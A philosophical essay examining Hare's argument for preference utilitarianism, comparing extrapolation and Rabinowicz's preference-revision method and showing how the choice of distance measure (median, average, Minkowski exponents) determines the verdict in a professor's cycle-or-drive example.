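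Hare also allowed for moral judgements that other judgements can override, but he thought of them as prima facie. A prima facie principle seems to apply at first sight but may turn out, on reflection, not to hold in a particular case. For example, "Don't keep students waiting" would give the professor no reason to hurry if John and Mary had asked for another twenty minutes to prepare. A pro tanto judgement, by contrast, still counts even when other judgements override it. If John were waiting alone, the balance would be 4 - 3 = +1 and the professor ought to cycle, but his dislike of waiting would still count against cycling, and she might owe him an apology.

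The two kinds of judgement also belong to different stages of Hare's theory. As Elstein explains, Hare recommends prima facie principles for everyday decisions, when people lack time or information or are likely to favour themselves, and he calls the use of these principles intuitive thinking. In critical thinking, people examine these principles and settle conflicts between them. Hare's argument for utilitarianism is critical thinking, and the pro tanto judgements in step 2 are part of that argument, so they cannot be rules of thumb that the argument is supposed to assess.

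As far as Rabinowicz knows, Hare never considered pro tanto judgements. They depart from his theory because he held that moral judgements are overriding, and these are not. The professor applies universalizability before committing, even tentatively, to an overriding verdict. This departure does little to weaken Hare's argument, because her final judgement, the -1, can still be overriding, and little in his reasoning depends on overridingness.

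Prescriptivity is harder to reconcile with the method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who sincerely assents to an "ought" about herself has an overriding desire to act on it, which amounts to an intention if she thinks she can do so. The professor can want to cycle and also want not to, but she can't sensibly intend both. Her pro tanto judgements must therefore be prescriptions only in the weak sense in which any desire is a prescription.

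That weaker sense removes a difficulty elsewhere in Hare's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Napoleon would never have wanted to lose a battle. If imagining oneself as Napoleon meant fully endorsing what he wanted, nobody who imagined being him could prescribe defeat for everyone like him. Hare therefore needs the deliberator to give Napoleon's preferences some weight without letting them settle the matter, and a pro tanto prescription does this. The professor can take on John's wish that she hurry and still conclude that cycling would be right, even in the situation where she is John.

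### From a preference to a moral reason

Rabinowicz has doubts about step 2. The professor is looking for a moral judgement, so her *final* prescription has to be uniform. But he says he doesn't know what grounds she has for first turning each separate preference into a universal prescription.

A landlord who must paint three flats the same colour may prefer blue for one and white for the others. The requirement limits what he can choose, but it doesn't make him want blue in all three. Similarly, the professor may need a single verdict about three situations, but she doesn't have to want, even pro tanto, to cycle in the situations where she is the one waiting.

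Elstein answers that pro tanto judgements are best understood as judgements about moral reasons. When the professor counts a preference as an input to her overall moral judgement, she treats it as a moral reason. A moral reason in one situation must also be a moral reason in every situation with the same universal properties. Elstein argues that this is because judgements about moral reasons may simply be moral judgements, in which case universalizability covers them directly. If someone denies this, he replies that anyone who sees a moral reason to do something is committed to judging that it would be right, other things being equal. That moral judgement is universalizable, so the judgement about reasons that leads to it must be too.

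Elstein is surely right that moral reasons are universal. If John's dislike of waiting is a moral reason against cycling in s2, it must also be one in s1, where someone with exactly the same character is waiting for exactly as long. But the professor can use a preference as an input without treating it as a moral reason. Preference revision, which replaces the profile with the nearest uniform one, starts from the same three numbers and never applies any of them to another situation. Elstein could reply that if her +4 about s1 affects what she prescribes for s2, she is already treating it as relevant to s2. But the landlord's liking for blue in the first flat may affect the colour of the second only because the two have to match, even if he sees no merit in blue for the second.

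Calling every preference a moral reason is also a substantial claim. Suppose that neither student minds waiting, so that the profile is (+4, 0, 0). The balance is then +4, so the professor morally *ought* to cycle. Most people would say only that she may if she likes. "Right, other things being equal" could mean only "permissible", but that reading would not explain how her wish can weigh against the students' wishes. A utilitarian will accept that she ought to cycle. Someone who does not yet have a moral theory could reasonably ask why a wish to ride a bicycle is a moral reason at all, rather than a perfectly good reason of another kind.

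Elstein denies that every preference is a moral reason, because he makes an exception for fanatics, whose preferences serve an ideal about how everyone should live. Suppose that Mary has gone home, and that only 1 of the professor's 4 units of preference is for the ride. The other 3 come from an ideal that nobody should drive to work. If the professor counts her whole preference, the balance is 4 - 3 = +1 and she ought to cycle. If John considers the same question using Elstein's restricted version of Conditional Reflection, he takes on only the part of her preference that concerns her own interests. He gets 1 - 3 = -2 and concludes that she ought to drive. They reach opposite conclusions even though they agree on all the facts and have both followed the method.

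Elstein finds this puzzling, because it suggests that morality is less objective than Hare hoped. He proposes that universalizability also apply to judgements about what should count. The professor cannot prescribe that her ideal count in the situation where she is John, since she would rightly leave it out there, so she must not count it in her own situation either. Her number then falls to +1, and she agrees with John that she ought to drive. Elstein thinks the same result follows more quickly from Hare's remark that the situations one has to imagine occupying include one's own actual situation. If so, the professor should count her own preferences, like everyone else's, only if Conditional Reflection would cover them.

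This answers Rabinowicz better than the claim about inputs does. The professor may universalize a preference because it expresses someone's interests, and must leave it out if it doesn't. But the argument now assumes that people's interests are moral reasons, which universalizability alone does not establish. Rabinowicz found no answer to his own question, but he suggests in his paper's abstract that simultaneous extrapolation may turn out to be the best repair for Hare's argument.

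Daskal's later account suggests another way to avoid the problem, because his deliberator reflects other people's informed moral prescriptions instead of their preferences. Moral prescriptions are universal from the start, so nobody has to explain how a preference became a universal prescription. Daskal does not present this as a reply to Rabinowicz, and his notes cite neither Rabinowicz nor Elstein. A drawback of this approach is that the deliberator must rely on values before she begins to balance.

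### Why add the strengths?

In step 3 the professor adds up the preferences. Hare's reason was that they are all now hers, so she should treat them as she treats conflicting preferences of her own. Elstein thinks that people do give strong preferences proportionately more weight within a single life.

In Hare's example of a motorist who moves his own bicycle, the motorist has one wish on each side, so he would do the same whether he added strengths or just followed the strongest wish. A better test of whether people add strengths has several weaker wishes on one side. Suppose nobody is waiting for the professor. Her wish to ride has strength 4, but her heavy bag counts against riding with strength 3, and her dislike of arriving hot counts against it with strength 2. It seems natural for her to add the two drawbacks and take the car.

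Adding is less natural when wishes overlap. If the drawbacks were a wet road and muddy shoes, part of her objection to the road might *be* the mud. Let r be the amount that she would count twice. The balance is then

4 - (3 + 2 - r) = r - 1

and she should cycle if r is greater than 1. The students' preferences probably don't overlap in this way, since John's boredom is not part of Mary's.

People also refuse to trade off some of their wishes. A man who has given up drinking doesn't add up his thirst, his liking for company and the pleasure of a celebration to see whether they outweigh his resolution. If the professor were entitled to treat her reflected preferences this way, a single student could have a veto. A defender of addition could give the resolution a very high number, but that number would record how the man has decided to act, which may have little to do with how strongly he feels,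 and it could no longer explain why he should act that way.

Rawls's best-known objection to utilitarianism is that it does not respect the separateness of persons. The professor gets the benefit herself when she gives up her ride for a lighter journey, but when she gives it up for John and Mary, she bears the loss and they get the benefit. Elstein denies that the objection succeeds against Hare's version of utilitarianism, but it still gives a reason to doubt that a rule for conflicts within one life automatically applies to conflicts between people, even if one of them has taken on everybody's preferences.

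Addition also gives numbers a power that they lacked under one-at-a-time extrapolation. Suppose ten colleagues hold, each with strength 1, that professors should cycle to work. None of these preferences could defeat even Mary's -2, but together they change the original balance to

4 - 3 - 2 + 10 = +9

Hare worried about fanatics who agree with one another and whose combined preferences outweigh those of their victims. Elstein replies that the fanatics' preferences are external, so nobody, including a fellow fanatic, has to reflect them. Each fanatic therefore has to weigh only his own preference against those of all the victims.

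Any sum also needs a common scale. Elstein believes that the only plausible way to get one is to take it as an axiom that each person's preferences, considered overall, are as strong as anyone else's. How much a preference counts then depends on its strength relative to the same person's other preferences. On a simple version of this, the professor's wish to cycle makes up 4 per cent of everything she cares about, John's dislike of waiting 3 per cent of what he cares about, and Mary's 2 per cent. The sum is -1, as before. Now suppose that Mary takes up several new causes, and her dislike of waiting shrinks to half a per cent of the total, though waiting bores her as much as it ever did. The sum becomes

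4 - 3 - 0.5 = +0.5

and the professor ought to cycle. It may be fair that nobody counts for more by wanting a great many things very badly. But fairness is a moral consideration, and Hare had hoped to derive the equal weight of persons from his argument without putting it into the scale beforehand.

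## Revising preferences to the nearest uniform set

Under the method that Rabinowicz and Strömberg proposed, the professor looks for the uniform profile closest to her present one. The landlord with three flats to paint could similarly ask which single colour departs least from what he would like in each. She leaves each preference attached to the situation it concerns, so she doesn't need Elstein's argument that each is a moral reason. The No-Conflict Problem doesn't arise either, because her +4 about s1 and her -3 about s2 need not oppose each other. It is enough that no uniform profile contains both.

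### Profiles as points

If only John were waiting, the professor's profile would have two numbers, (+4, -3). On graph paper, this is the point four squares to the right of the origin and three squares down. Every uniform profile, (x, x), would lie on the diagonal that rises from left to right through the origin. With Mary there as well, the profile (+4, -3, -2) is a point in three-dimensional space, and the uniform profiles again form a straight line. With n people, the space has n dimensions and the calculation is the same.

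The method has three steps:

1. The professor forms her profile, as she does for extrapolation.
2. She considers only profiles of the form (x, x, …, x).
3. She adopts the one that lies nearest to her own profile. If its x is positive she ought to cycle, and if it is negative she ought to drive.

Rabinowicz points out that universalizability imposes two constraints on this procedure. Under the uniformity constraint, the professor's final preference must be the same for every situation, whatever position she occupies in it. Under the impartiality constraint, the measure of distance must treat all positions alike, so that swapping positions leaves distances unchanged. For example, (+4, -3, -2) and (-3, +4, -2) must be equally far from (0, 0, 0). Without this second constraint, the professor could reach a uniform profile and still favour herself by using a measure that counted changes to her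 preference about s1 more heavily than the others.

### Why the average is nearest

Rabinowicz works with ordinary straight-line distance, which mathematicians call Euclidean. Between two profiles (v1, …, vn) and (w1, …, wn) it is

√[(v1 - w1)² + (v2 - w2)² + … + (vn - wn)²]

Other measures are possible, and in the abstract of *Utylitaryzm preferencji poprzez zmianę preferencji?* (2010), the Polish version of his paper, Rabinowicz singles out the choice among them as a difficulty. With the Euclidean measure, these are the distances from the professor's profile to a few uniform ones:

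| Uniform profile | Distance from (+4, -3, -2) |
|---|---|
| (+4, +4, +4) | √85, about 9.22 |
| (-3, -3, -3) | √50, about 7.07 |
| (-1, -1, -1) | √30, about 5.48 |
| (0, 0, 0) | √29, about 5.39 |
| (-1/3, -1/3, -1/3) | √(86/3), about 5.35 |

No uniform profile is nearer than the last one. To prove this for any number of people, it is easier to work with the square of the distance, which is smallest at the same x:

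D(x) = (v1 - x)² + (v2 - x)² + … + (vn - x)²

The derivative of D(x) is

-2[(v1 - x) + (v2 - x) + … + (vn - x)]

This is zero when v1 + v2 + … + vn = nx, that is, when

x = (v1 + v2 + … + vn)/n

The second derivative is 2n, which is positive, so this x gives a minimum. The nearest uniform profile therefore has the average of the original numbers in every place. For the professor,

x = (4 - 3 - 2)/3 = -1/3

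and she drives.

Elstein pictures the minimal change as the shortest path from the profile to the line on which all the numbers are equal. This path meets the line at a right angle. On the graph paper, the path from (+4, -3) goes three and a half squares left and three and a half up, and reaches the diagonal at (+1/2, +1/2). In three dimensions, the professor lowers her preference about s1 by 13/3 and raises the other two by 8/3 and 5/3. The decrease equals the sum of the increases, which is the condition for the path to be perpendicular to the line.

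The average always has the same sign as the utilitarian sum, so the method gives the utilitarian verdict in the cases where extrapolating one preference at a time went wrong. For (+4, +4, -5), the average is +1, so the professor should cycle. With a hundred students waiting, each with a preference of -3, the average is -296/101, or about -2.9, so she should drive. The average and the sum could lead to different choices only if her action affected how many people there were.

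The impartiality constraint is essential to this result. Suppose the professor multiplied the squared change in her preference about s1 by some weight w. The nearest uniform profile would then have

x = (4w - 3 - 2)/(w + 2)

which is positive whenever w is above 1.25. With w = 2 she would get +3/4 and cycle. If John used the same rule and gave double weight to the position *he* actually occupies, he would get (4 - 6 - 2)/4 = -1 and conclude that she ought to drive. Universalizability seems to rule out such a measure, because the verdict would depend on who was deliberating.

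Universalizability doesn't obviously rule out a measure that gives double weight to the position of whoever owns the bicycle. With that measure the professor, John and Mary would all get +3/4, and the rule mentions no individual. The impartiality constraint still forbids it, because swapping the owner's position with a student's would change the distance. Rabinowicz says that favouring the actual situation would go against the spirit of universalizability. That is fair, but the constraint he adopts excludes more than this kind of favouritism. Gale's complaint that universalizability permits a rule of double weight for owners therefore applies to revision too, and someone who likes that rule will want to know what justifies the stronger constraint.

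### Choosing among several options

While the professor could only cycle or drive, one signed number per situation was enough. If she could also take the bus, she needs a number for each option in each situation. Rabinowicz arranges these in a matrix, with a row for each action and a column for each situation. The table below uses new figures, in which a higher number means a stronger preference:

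| | s1 (her own position) | s2 (John's) | s3 (Mary's) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bus | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11/3 |
| Car | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Universalizability now requires every row to be uniform. The professor may rate the car above the bus, but she must give the car the same number in all three situations. She looks for the nearest matrix with uniform rows, measuring distance as before by the square root of the sum of the squared differences in all nine cells. The number she chooses for the bus affects only the differences in the bus row, so she can deal with each row separately. By the proof above, the best number for each row is its average. In the revised matrix, every cell is 3 in the bike row, 11/3 in the bus row and 4 in the car row, so she takes the car.

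The bus, which is everybody's second choice, loses narrowly. If Mary's figure for the car had been 4 instead of 5, the bus and the car would have tied. Adding a taxi would not change the order of the other three options, because the professor averages each row on its own. Her method also avoids the deadlock that can arise among three options on Elstein's reading of Hare.

The zero in the matrix is arbitrary because the choice depends only on how far apart the options are, whereas zero in the two-option profile stood for indifference between cycling and driving. Rabinowicz assumes an interval scale, which fixes the relative sizes of differences but not the zero, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) credits Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, with the formal tools for representing the strength of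 preferences on such a scale. If the professor adds 10 to every cell, every average rises by 10. If she adds 10 to John's column alone, every average rises by 10/3. In both cases the car still leads the bus by 1/3.

However, every column must use the same unit. If the professor tripled only her own figures, as she might if she measured her preferences in smaller steps, the averages would be 7 for the bike, 19/3 for the bus and 14/3 for the car. She would cycle, although nobody's preferences had changed. Revision therefore still requires unit comparisons between people and doesn't solve the problem of comparing the strengths of their preferences.

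### What a change of preference costs

The idea that the professor should change her preferences as little as possible comes from the theory of belief revision. In Peter Gärdenfors's 1988 formulation, the theory's Principle of Minimal Change requires a change of belief to be "the minimal one needed to accommodate the epistemic input". If the secretary tells the professor that the meeting room has moved upstairs, the professor should give up her belief about the room and keep her beliefs about the students' names and the day of the week.

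Rabinowicz gives two reasons for being conservative about beliefs. A responsible believer doesn't add beliefs she has no grounds for, and giving up a belief seems like a loss to the person who has it, since she takes it to be true. Changing a preference doesn't seem to involve a similar loss. If the professor stops liking marmalade, she may regret the change, but she hasn't given up something she took to be true.

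She would lose something she took to be true if preferences were beliefs that certain things are valuable. Rabinowicz finds this view highly questionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common reply that we fault a belief for failing to fit the world, whereas a person with a desire tries to make the world fit the desire. Hare could hardly accept the view either, because it would make accepting a moral prescription a kind of believing, and he thought that moral judgements do more than describe.

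Averaging makes sense for estimates of the same quantity. If three thermometers in one room show different temperatures, their average is a sensible estimate of the true one. In later work, Rabinowicz considers combining several people's judgements by minimising the average distance from them, and there one can ask how close the result is likely to be to the truth. Treating preferences as beliefs would explain why they are averaged too. But the professor's +4 and John's -3 differ because she would enjoy the ride and he has to wait for her, not because either is wrong about a quantity they are both estimating.

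Researchers in logic and computer science have nonetheless applied minimal change to preferences. Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, define ways of removing and revising preferences, modelled on a standard theory of belief revision. Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, study how to revise a preference ordering in response to input from an authoritative source without giving up more information than necessary. This work makes the principle of minimal change precise, but it doesn't give the professor a reason to follow it.

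The principle also leaves much undetermined until someone specifies how to measure change. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person ranks three brands of mustard A, B, C, then tires of A and comes to like C better. Her new ranking could be C, A, B or C, B, A, and the new preference alone does not determine which. One remedy is to specify which brand should move. The professor has numbers and a formula for distance, so she gets a single answer, but a defender of the method has to justify the formula as well as the principle.

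Rabinowicz's own tentative suggestion is mental economy. Changing one's preferences is not easy, and larger changes may be harder than smaller ones. This is psychologically plausible, but it fits badly with the impartiality constraint. The professor may have loved cycling on fine mornings for years, while her preferences about being John and being Mary are only a few minutes old. If the new preferences are easier to change, a measure of effort should give more weight to changes in her preference about s1, and any weight above 1.25 would lead her to cycle.

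The size of the revision is also a strange basis for the verdict. The professor could avoid a preference for driving by becoming indifferent in all three situations, and (0, 0, 0) is only about 0.5% further from her profile than the nearest uniform profile is. It is hard to believe that she ought to drive because becoming indifferent would take slightly more effort. Even if it took much more, the effort would be hers, and it is unclear why her effort should determine how long John and Mary have to wait.

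The distance between a person's number and the revised one doesn't measure what that person loses. When the professor settles on -1/3 she drives, which is what John wants, although the new number is 8/3 away from his -3. So the method can't be defended on the ground that each number represents what somebody wants and a large departure from it is therefore a loss to that person. Hare also couldn't simply assume that the professor should keep other people's losses small, since that is a moral principle very close to the one he was trying to prove.

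### Preferring, prescribing and intending

Revision produces a preference, which counts as a moral judgement only if accepting a prescription is a form of preferring, as Hare thought. Rabinowicz remarks that this seems to presuppose a rather simplistic view of our mental life. He cites Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 for distinguishing carefully between desires and intentions.

The distinction matters if the professor's circumstances change. When she extrapolates all her preferences at once, her wish to cycle is outweighed but keeps its strength of +4. When she revises them, -1/3 replaces the +4, so she no longer wants to cycle. Suppose the secretary now rings back to say that Mary has gone home. On the original numbers the average is (4 - 3)/2 = +1/2, and the professor ought to cycle. But if she has revised her preferences, her preference about s1 is now -1/3. John's preference that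 she drive still has strength 3, so the new average is (-1/3 - 3)/2 = -5/3. She therefore drives, because the revision discarded the original +4, which she needed for this second decision.

The obvious remedy is for her to keep her original preferences and form a uniform set alongside them, as a judgement she accepts and can withdraw when the facts change. That requires distinguishing what she wants from what she prescribes. If the prescription is more like one of Bratman's intentions, she can still want to cycle while intending to drive. But then she hasn't changed any of her preferences, so a principle about changing them as little as possible no longer applies. She could still look for the intention that best fits her preferences, which may well be a better idea, but the analogy with giving up beliefs wouldn't support it.

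Strength raises a related difficulty. Preferences come in degrees, but in deciding how to travel, a person simply intends to drive or doesn't. If a universal prescription has a direction and no strength, the numbers in the revised profile need only have the same sign. To remove all opposition to cycling, the professor would raise the -3 and the -2 to zero. This takes her to (+4, 0, 0), at a distance of

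√(3² + 2²) = √13, or about 3.6

To remove all opposition to driving, she would lower the +4 to zero, a distance of 4. Some profiles that favour cycling in every situation are therefore nearer to her starting point than any that favour driving, so she would cycle. The method yields utilitarianism only if the uniformity constraint covers strength as well as direction. That is a natural demand if prescriptions are preferences, but much less so otherwise.

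It is also doubtful that the professor can acquire a preference because a calculation requires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Elijah Millgram (1998) about a car salesman who, to sell more, makes himself like the useless extras his firm offers. When the firm lays him off, the dealer offers him a car fitted with all of them. He remembers how he came to like them and chooses not to act on the preference. Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine desire. The professor, too, would remember that she adopted her -1/3 to satisfy a constraint. Her case is somewhat better, because the salesman lost his reason for liking the extras when he lost his job, while she keeps hers as long as she wants to make a moral judgement. But this suggests that she sticks to driving because she is committed to that judgement, not because she has a new preference with a strength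 of one third.

### How much of Hare's argument is left

Rabinowicz acknowledges that the method departs from Hare in one large respect, by giving up the idea of resolving a conflict within one person. The professor replaces her preferences because their pattern is not uniform, not because they oppose each other. Elstein adds that Hare used universalizability to generate new preferences about the hypothetical situations, whereas revision uses it only to enforce uniformity. He considers the proposal closer to a reconstruction of Hare's argument than to a charitable reading of it.

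A good argument for utilitarianism need not be Hare's, but Hare's reason for weighing preferences by their strength was that they conflict within one person. In revision, the professor compares strengths only through the formula for distance. Rabinowicz, who helped to devise the method, came to think simultaneous extrapolation "somewhat less question-begging" than revision. That seems right about impartiality, because a defender of revision has to build equal treatment of all positions into the measure before the professor begins. The defender must also explain why the professor should square the differences between her old and new preferences instead of simply adding them up.

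## How the choice of distance decides the verdict

If the professor adds up the differences without squaring them, the distance between two profiles is

|v1 - w1| + |v2 - w2| + … + |vn - wn|

The bars mean that she counts the size of each difference and ignores its sign. This is called city-block distance, because it is how far someone has to travel between two points in a city whose streets form a grid. Rabinowicz calls it the simplest measure she might use, but it leads her to a different uniform profile. The city-block distance from (+4, -3, -2) to the average, (-1/3, -1/3, -1/3), is 26/3, or about 8.67. The distance to (-2, -2, -2) is only

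6 + 1 + 0 = 7

and no uniform profile is nearer.

The median, or middle value, of her three numbers is -2. Moving x up from -2 brings it closer to +4 but takes it further, by the same amount, from each of the other two numbers. Moving it down towards -3 brings it closer to -3 but takes it further from the other two. The total distance rises in both cases.

### From the median to the midpoint

City-block and Euclidean distance both belong to a family named after the mathematician Hermann Minkowski. To find a Minkowski distance, the professor raises each difference to some power k, which must be at least 1, adds up the results and takes the kth root of

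|v1 - w1|ᵏ + |v2 - w2|ᵏ + … + |vn - wn|ᵏ

This is city-block distance when k = 1 and Euclidean distance when k = 2. The higher k is, the more the large differences dominate the total. As k grows without limit, the distance approaches the largest single difference. The nearest uniform profile then has x at the midpoint between the highest and lowest numbers, since any other x would be further from one of them.

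All these measures satisfy the impartiality constraint, because swapping two positions only changes the order of the terms. Rabinowicz suggests one further condition, that the distance should increase with the differences, but he admits that the two conditions do not take us very far. The table gives the nearest x for four profiles:

| Measure | (+4, -3, -2) | (+3, -2) | (+6, 0, -3) | (+10, -1, -1) |
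|---|---|---|---|---|
| City-block (k = 1) | -2 | anything from -2 to +3 | 0 | -1 |
| Euclidean (k = 2) | -1/3 | +1/2 | +1 | +8/3 |
| k = 3 | about +0.17 | +1/2 | about +1.39 | about +3.56 |
| Largest difference | +1/2 | +1/2 | +3/2 | +9/2 |

In the original example, the professor drives by the first two measures and cycles by the last two. At k = 3, the nearest x satisfies

(4 - x)² = (x + 3)² + (x + 2)²

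which gives x = √84 - 9, or about +0.17. The verdict changes when k is about 2.51.

Rabinowicz uses (+3, -2) to show that city-block distance may not give an answer. Every uniform profile from (-2, -2) to (+3, +3) is at distance 5 from it, because moving the shared number closer to +3 moves it equally far from -2. Some of these profiles favour cycling and some favour driving. Every k above 1 gives +1/2, since with two people the midpoint is also the average.

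His other case, (+6, 0, -3), has a unique median, but it is 0, so the professor ends up indifferent although the utilitarian sum is +3. Rabinowicz points out that the median would still be 0 if her +6 were any higher number, so wanting the ride more would not change the result.

The median and the average are both negative in the original example, but they have opposite signs for (+10, -1, -1), so the choice between them matters to the utilitarian. Here the professor cares a great deal about her ride and the students hardly mind waiting. The sum is +8, but the median is -1, so she drives by the city-block measure.

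### The fairness puzzle

Rabinowicz credits the philosopher Christian List with a puzzle about these results. The Euclidean measure squares differences, so a difference of 4 counts four times as much as a difference of 2. It therefore favours a uniform profile that departs from all the original preferences to a similar extent over one that fits some of them closely and others badly. As the original preferences mirror those of the professor, John and Mary, this looks like a concern for fairness between them. But preference utilitarians care only about how much satisfaction there is, not who gets it. One would expect them to want city-block distance, which counts every unit of difference equally, yet the Euclidean measure yields their answer.

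Rabinowicz writes, "I wish I knew the answer to this puzzling question." He adds that more fairness doesn't help, because the measure based only on the largest difference gives +3/2 for (+6, 0, -3), whose average is +1.

Elstein isn't sure that this is a kind of fairness. He describes the Euclidean measure as giving more weight to stronger preferences or, more precisely, to those that differ most from other people's. The preference that differs most can be a weak one. In (+5, +5, -1), the average is +3, which is 2 away from each strong preference and 4 away from the weak one. Squaring gives extra weight to the larger gap only because the person with the -1 disagrees with the others, and it would be odd to call that fairness to someone who hardly cares.

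Elstein also suggests a reason for using the Euclidean measure. He thinks we already average our own conflicting wishes when the two measures would resolve the conflict differently. By using the Euclidean measure, the professor would treat other people's preferences as she treats her own. Suppose nobody is waiting for her, and she wants to ride with strength 10 but slightly dislikes her helmet and the headwind, each with strength 1. By the city-block measure she should take the car, because two of her three wishes are against riding, but hardly anyone decides like that. The example counts against the median, though it does not single out the average, since she should ride for every k above about 1.3.

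### How strongly each preference pulls

Part of an answer to the puzzle, which neither Rabinowicz nor Elstein gives, comes from working out how k affects the sign of x. In a choice between two options, only the sign matters. The professor is looking for the x that minimises

D(x) = |v1 - x|ᵏ + |v2 - x|ᵏ + … + |vn - x|ᵏ

When k is above 1, the graph of D is a smooth curve with a single lowest point. This point lies to the right of zero exactly when the curve slopes downwards at zero. Write sign(v) for +1 if v is positive, -1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. The slope at x = 0 is then

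-k[sign(v1)|v1|ᵏ⁻¹ + … + sign(vn)|vn|ᵏ⁻¹]

so the chosen x is positive exactly when

sign(v1)|v1|ᵏ⁻¹ + … + sign(vn)|vn|ᵏ⁻¹ > 0

Each preference pulls the verdict in its own direction, and the size of the pull is its strength to the power k - 1. For the original example:

| k | Pull of +4 | Pull of -3 | Pull of -2 | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| just above 1 | about +1 | about -1 | about -1 | about -1 | drive |
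| 2 | +4 | -3 | -2 | -1 | drive |
| 3 | +16 | -9 | -4 | +3 | cycle |
| 4 | +64 | -27 | -8 | +29 | cycle |

A preference's pull is proportional to its strength only at k = 2, where the total is the utilitarian sum. As k approaches 1, every preference counts equally, however strong it is. As k increases, the strongest preference counts for more. With a hundred students waiting, each with a preference of -3, the professor's +4 wins once k is above about 17. In the limit as k grows, distance is just the largest difference, and the strongest preference always wins unless an equally strong one opposes it. Rabinowicz found the same rule in one-at-a-time extrapolation, so a defender of revision who used the largest-difference measure would get the verdicts that revision was meant to avoid.

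The position of x depends on how fast the total distance falls as x moves towards a given preference. With city-block distance, moving one unit towards a preference reduces the distance to it by one unit, whether it is one unit away or ten, so a distant preference has no more influence on x than a near one. With squared distances, the reduction from a small step is proportional to how far away the preference is. A utilitarian needs influence to be proportional to strength, so squared distance is the utilitarian choice, even though city-block distance seems utilitarian because it counts every unit of difference equally.

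By the same formula, the professor should choose the option for which the frustrated strengths, each raised to the power k - 1, have the smaller total. Cycling frustrates two preferences, of strengths 3 and 2, and driving frustrates one of strength 4. At k = 2 she compares 5 with 4, and so drives. At k = 3 she compares 3² + 2² = 13 with 4² = 16, and cycles because the method now gives extra weight to a large loss that falls on one person. So if fairness means special concern for whoever stands to lose most, the method includes it only when k is above 2, which rules out the Euclidean measure. Below k = 2, a large loss gets less than proportional weight.

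List's expectation would be right if each person's loss were the distance between her number and x. *Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem of this kind, in which a town must divide its budget and each resident proposes a division. A resident's dissatisfaction is the total difference between her proposal and the outcome. The paper finds that the utilitarian rule, which minimises total dissatisfaction, tends to favour majorities, and that the average of the proposals does better on fairness. Suppose one resident wants to spend the whole budget on parks and two want to spend it all on roads. The utilitarian rule gives parks nothing, and the average gives them a third.

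In the town, moving the outcome a little towards someone's proposal leaves that person a little less dissatisfied. But the professor either cycles or drives. If she drives, John has what he wants, and it makes no difference to him whether her x was -3 or -1/3. The puzzle arises from treating his distance from x as his loss.

### The same rule for voting

Economists already know this family of rules. *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms* (Eguia and Xefteris, 2019) discusses rules for a society choosing between two alternatives. These rules raise the strength of each person's preference to a power ρ, make the result positive or negative depending on which alternative the person favours, and add up the results. As ρ falls to 0 the rule becomes majority rule, at ρ = 1 it is utilitarian, and as ρ grows without limit it follows the most intense preference. Revision with exponent k gives the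 same verdicts as the rule with ρ = k - 1.

They also show that squaring makes influence proportional when people buy votes. Suppose that buying a votes costs a² euros. The cost of one more vote then rises in proportion to the number already bought, so someone who cares three times as much as her neighbour buys about three times as many votes. If people value money equally, the alternative with more votes in a large society is therefore almost certain to be the one that the utilitarian sum favours. If the cost rises more steeply, the number of people on each side matters more. In a later version of the paper, Eguia and Xefteris give an example in which each member of a quarter of the population will pay ten times as much as anyone else to get their way. This minority wins if the elasticity of the cost function, which is 2 for a², is below 3.1. For the professor's method, this corresponds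 to a k above about 1.48.

According to the 2019 paper, a set of appealing axioms characterises the family. For example, the rule must ignore who holds which preference, treat the two alternatives alike, and give the same verdict if everyone's numbers are multiplied by the same factor. But these axioms allow any positive ρ, so someone could accept all of them and still use k = 3.

### Whether k = 2 assumes utilitarianism

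Given the derivation, an obvious reason to choose k = 2 is that every preference should count in proportion to its strength, whoever holds it. But for two options, this principle is preference utilitarianism, so a defender of Hare who gives this reason assumes the conclusion that the geometry was supposed to establish.

Some recent axiomatic work on averaging has the same limitation when used to defend k = 2. In *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) compare two rules that John Kemeny proposed in 1959 for combining several rankings into one. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs on which they disagree. The median rule minimises the total distance, and the mean rule minimises the total squared distance. If a traveller sorts hotels by price with weight 60%, reviews with 30% and location with 10%, the median rule returns the ranking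 by price, while the mean rule gives the other criteria some influence. If there are two rankings, weighted 70% and 30%, that disagree about ten pairs of hotels, the mean rule's result agrees with the heavier ranking on seven of those pairs and with the lighter one on three.

Lederer and colleagues prove that the mean rule is the only one that satisfies both this kind of proportionality for two rankings and three more technical axioms. Their result supports the link between squaring and proportional influence, but proportionality is one of its premises. However, *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025) shows that when there are many rankings, the mean rule can give no representation to a minority that deserves some.

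Elkind and colleagues use axioms that sound less utilitarian. They show that when a budget has three or more items, the average is the only rule that meets three conditions: each item's share depends only on the shares people propose for it, any share that everyone proposes is adopted, and it doesn't matter who made which proposal. But this result depends on the shares having to add up to the whole budget, which medians taken item by item may not do. The numbers in the professor's profile don't have to add up to a fixed total, so she could take the median and satisfy all three conditions.

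Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, argue that the median performs better overall than the average for combining a group's judgements. With an odd number of people, the median is the only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. It is also insensitive to outliers. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 visitors to a fair had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. A few guesses of a million pounds would have barely changed the median but raised the average by thousands of pounds.

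This advantage doesn't carry over to preferences. It is sensible to limit the effect of a guess of a million pounds, because the guess is a mistake. But a preference of -300 that has survived correction measures how much someone minds, and a method that ignores its size leaves out what the professor most needs to know.

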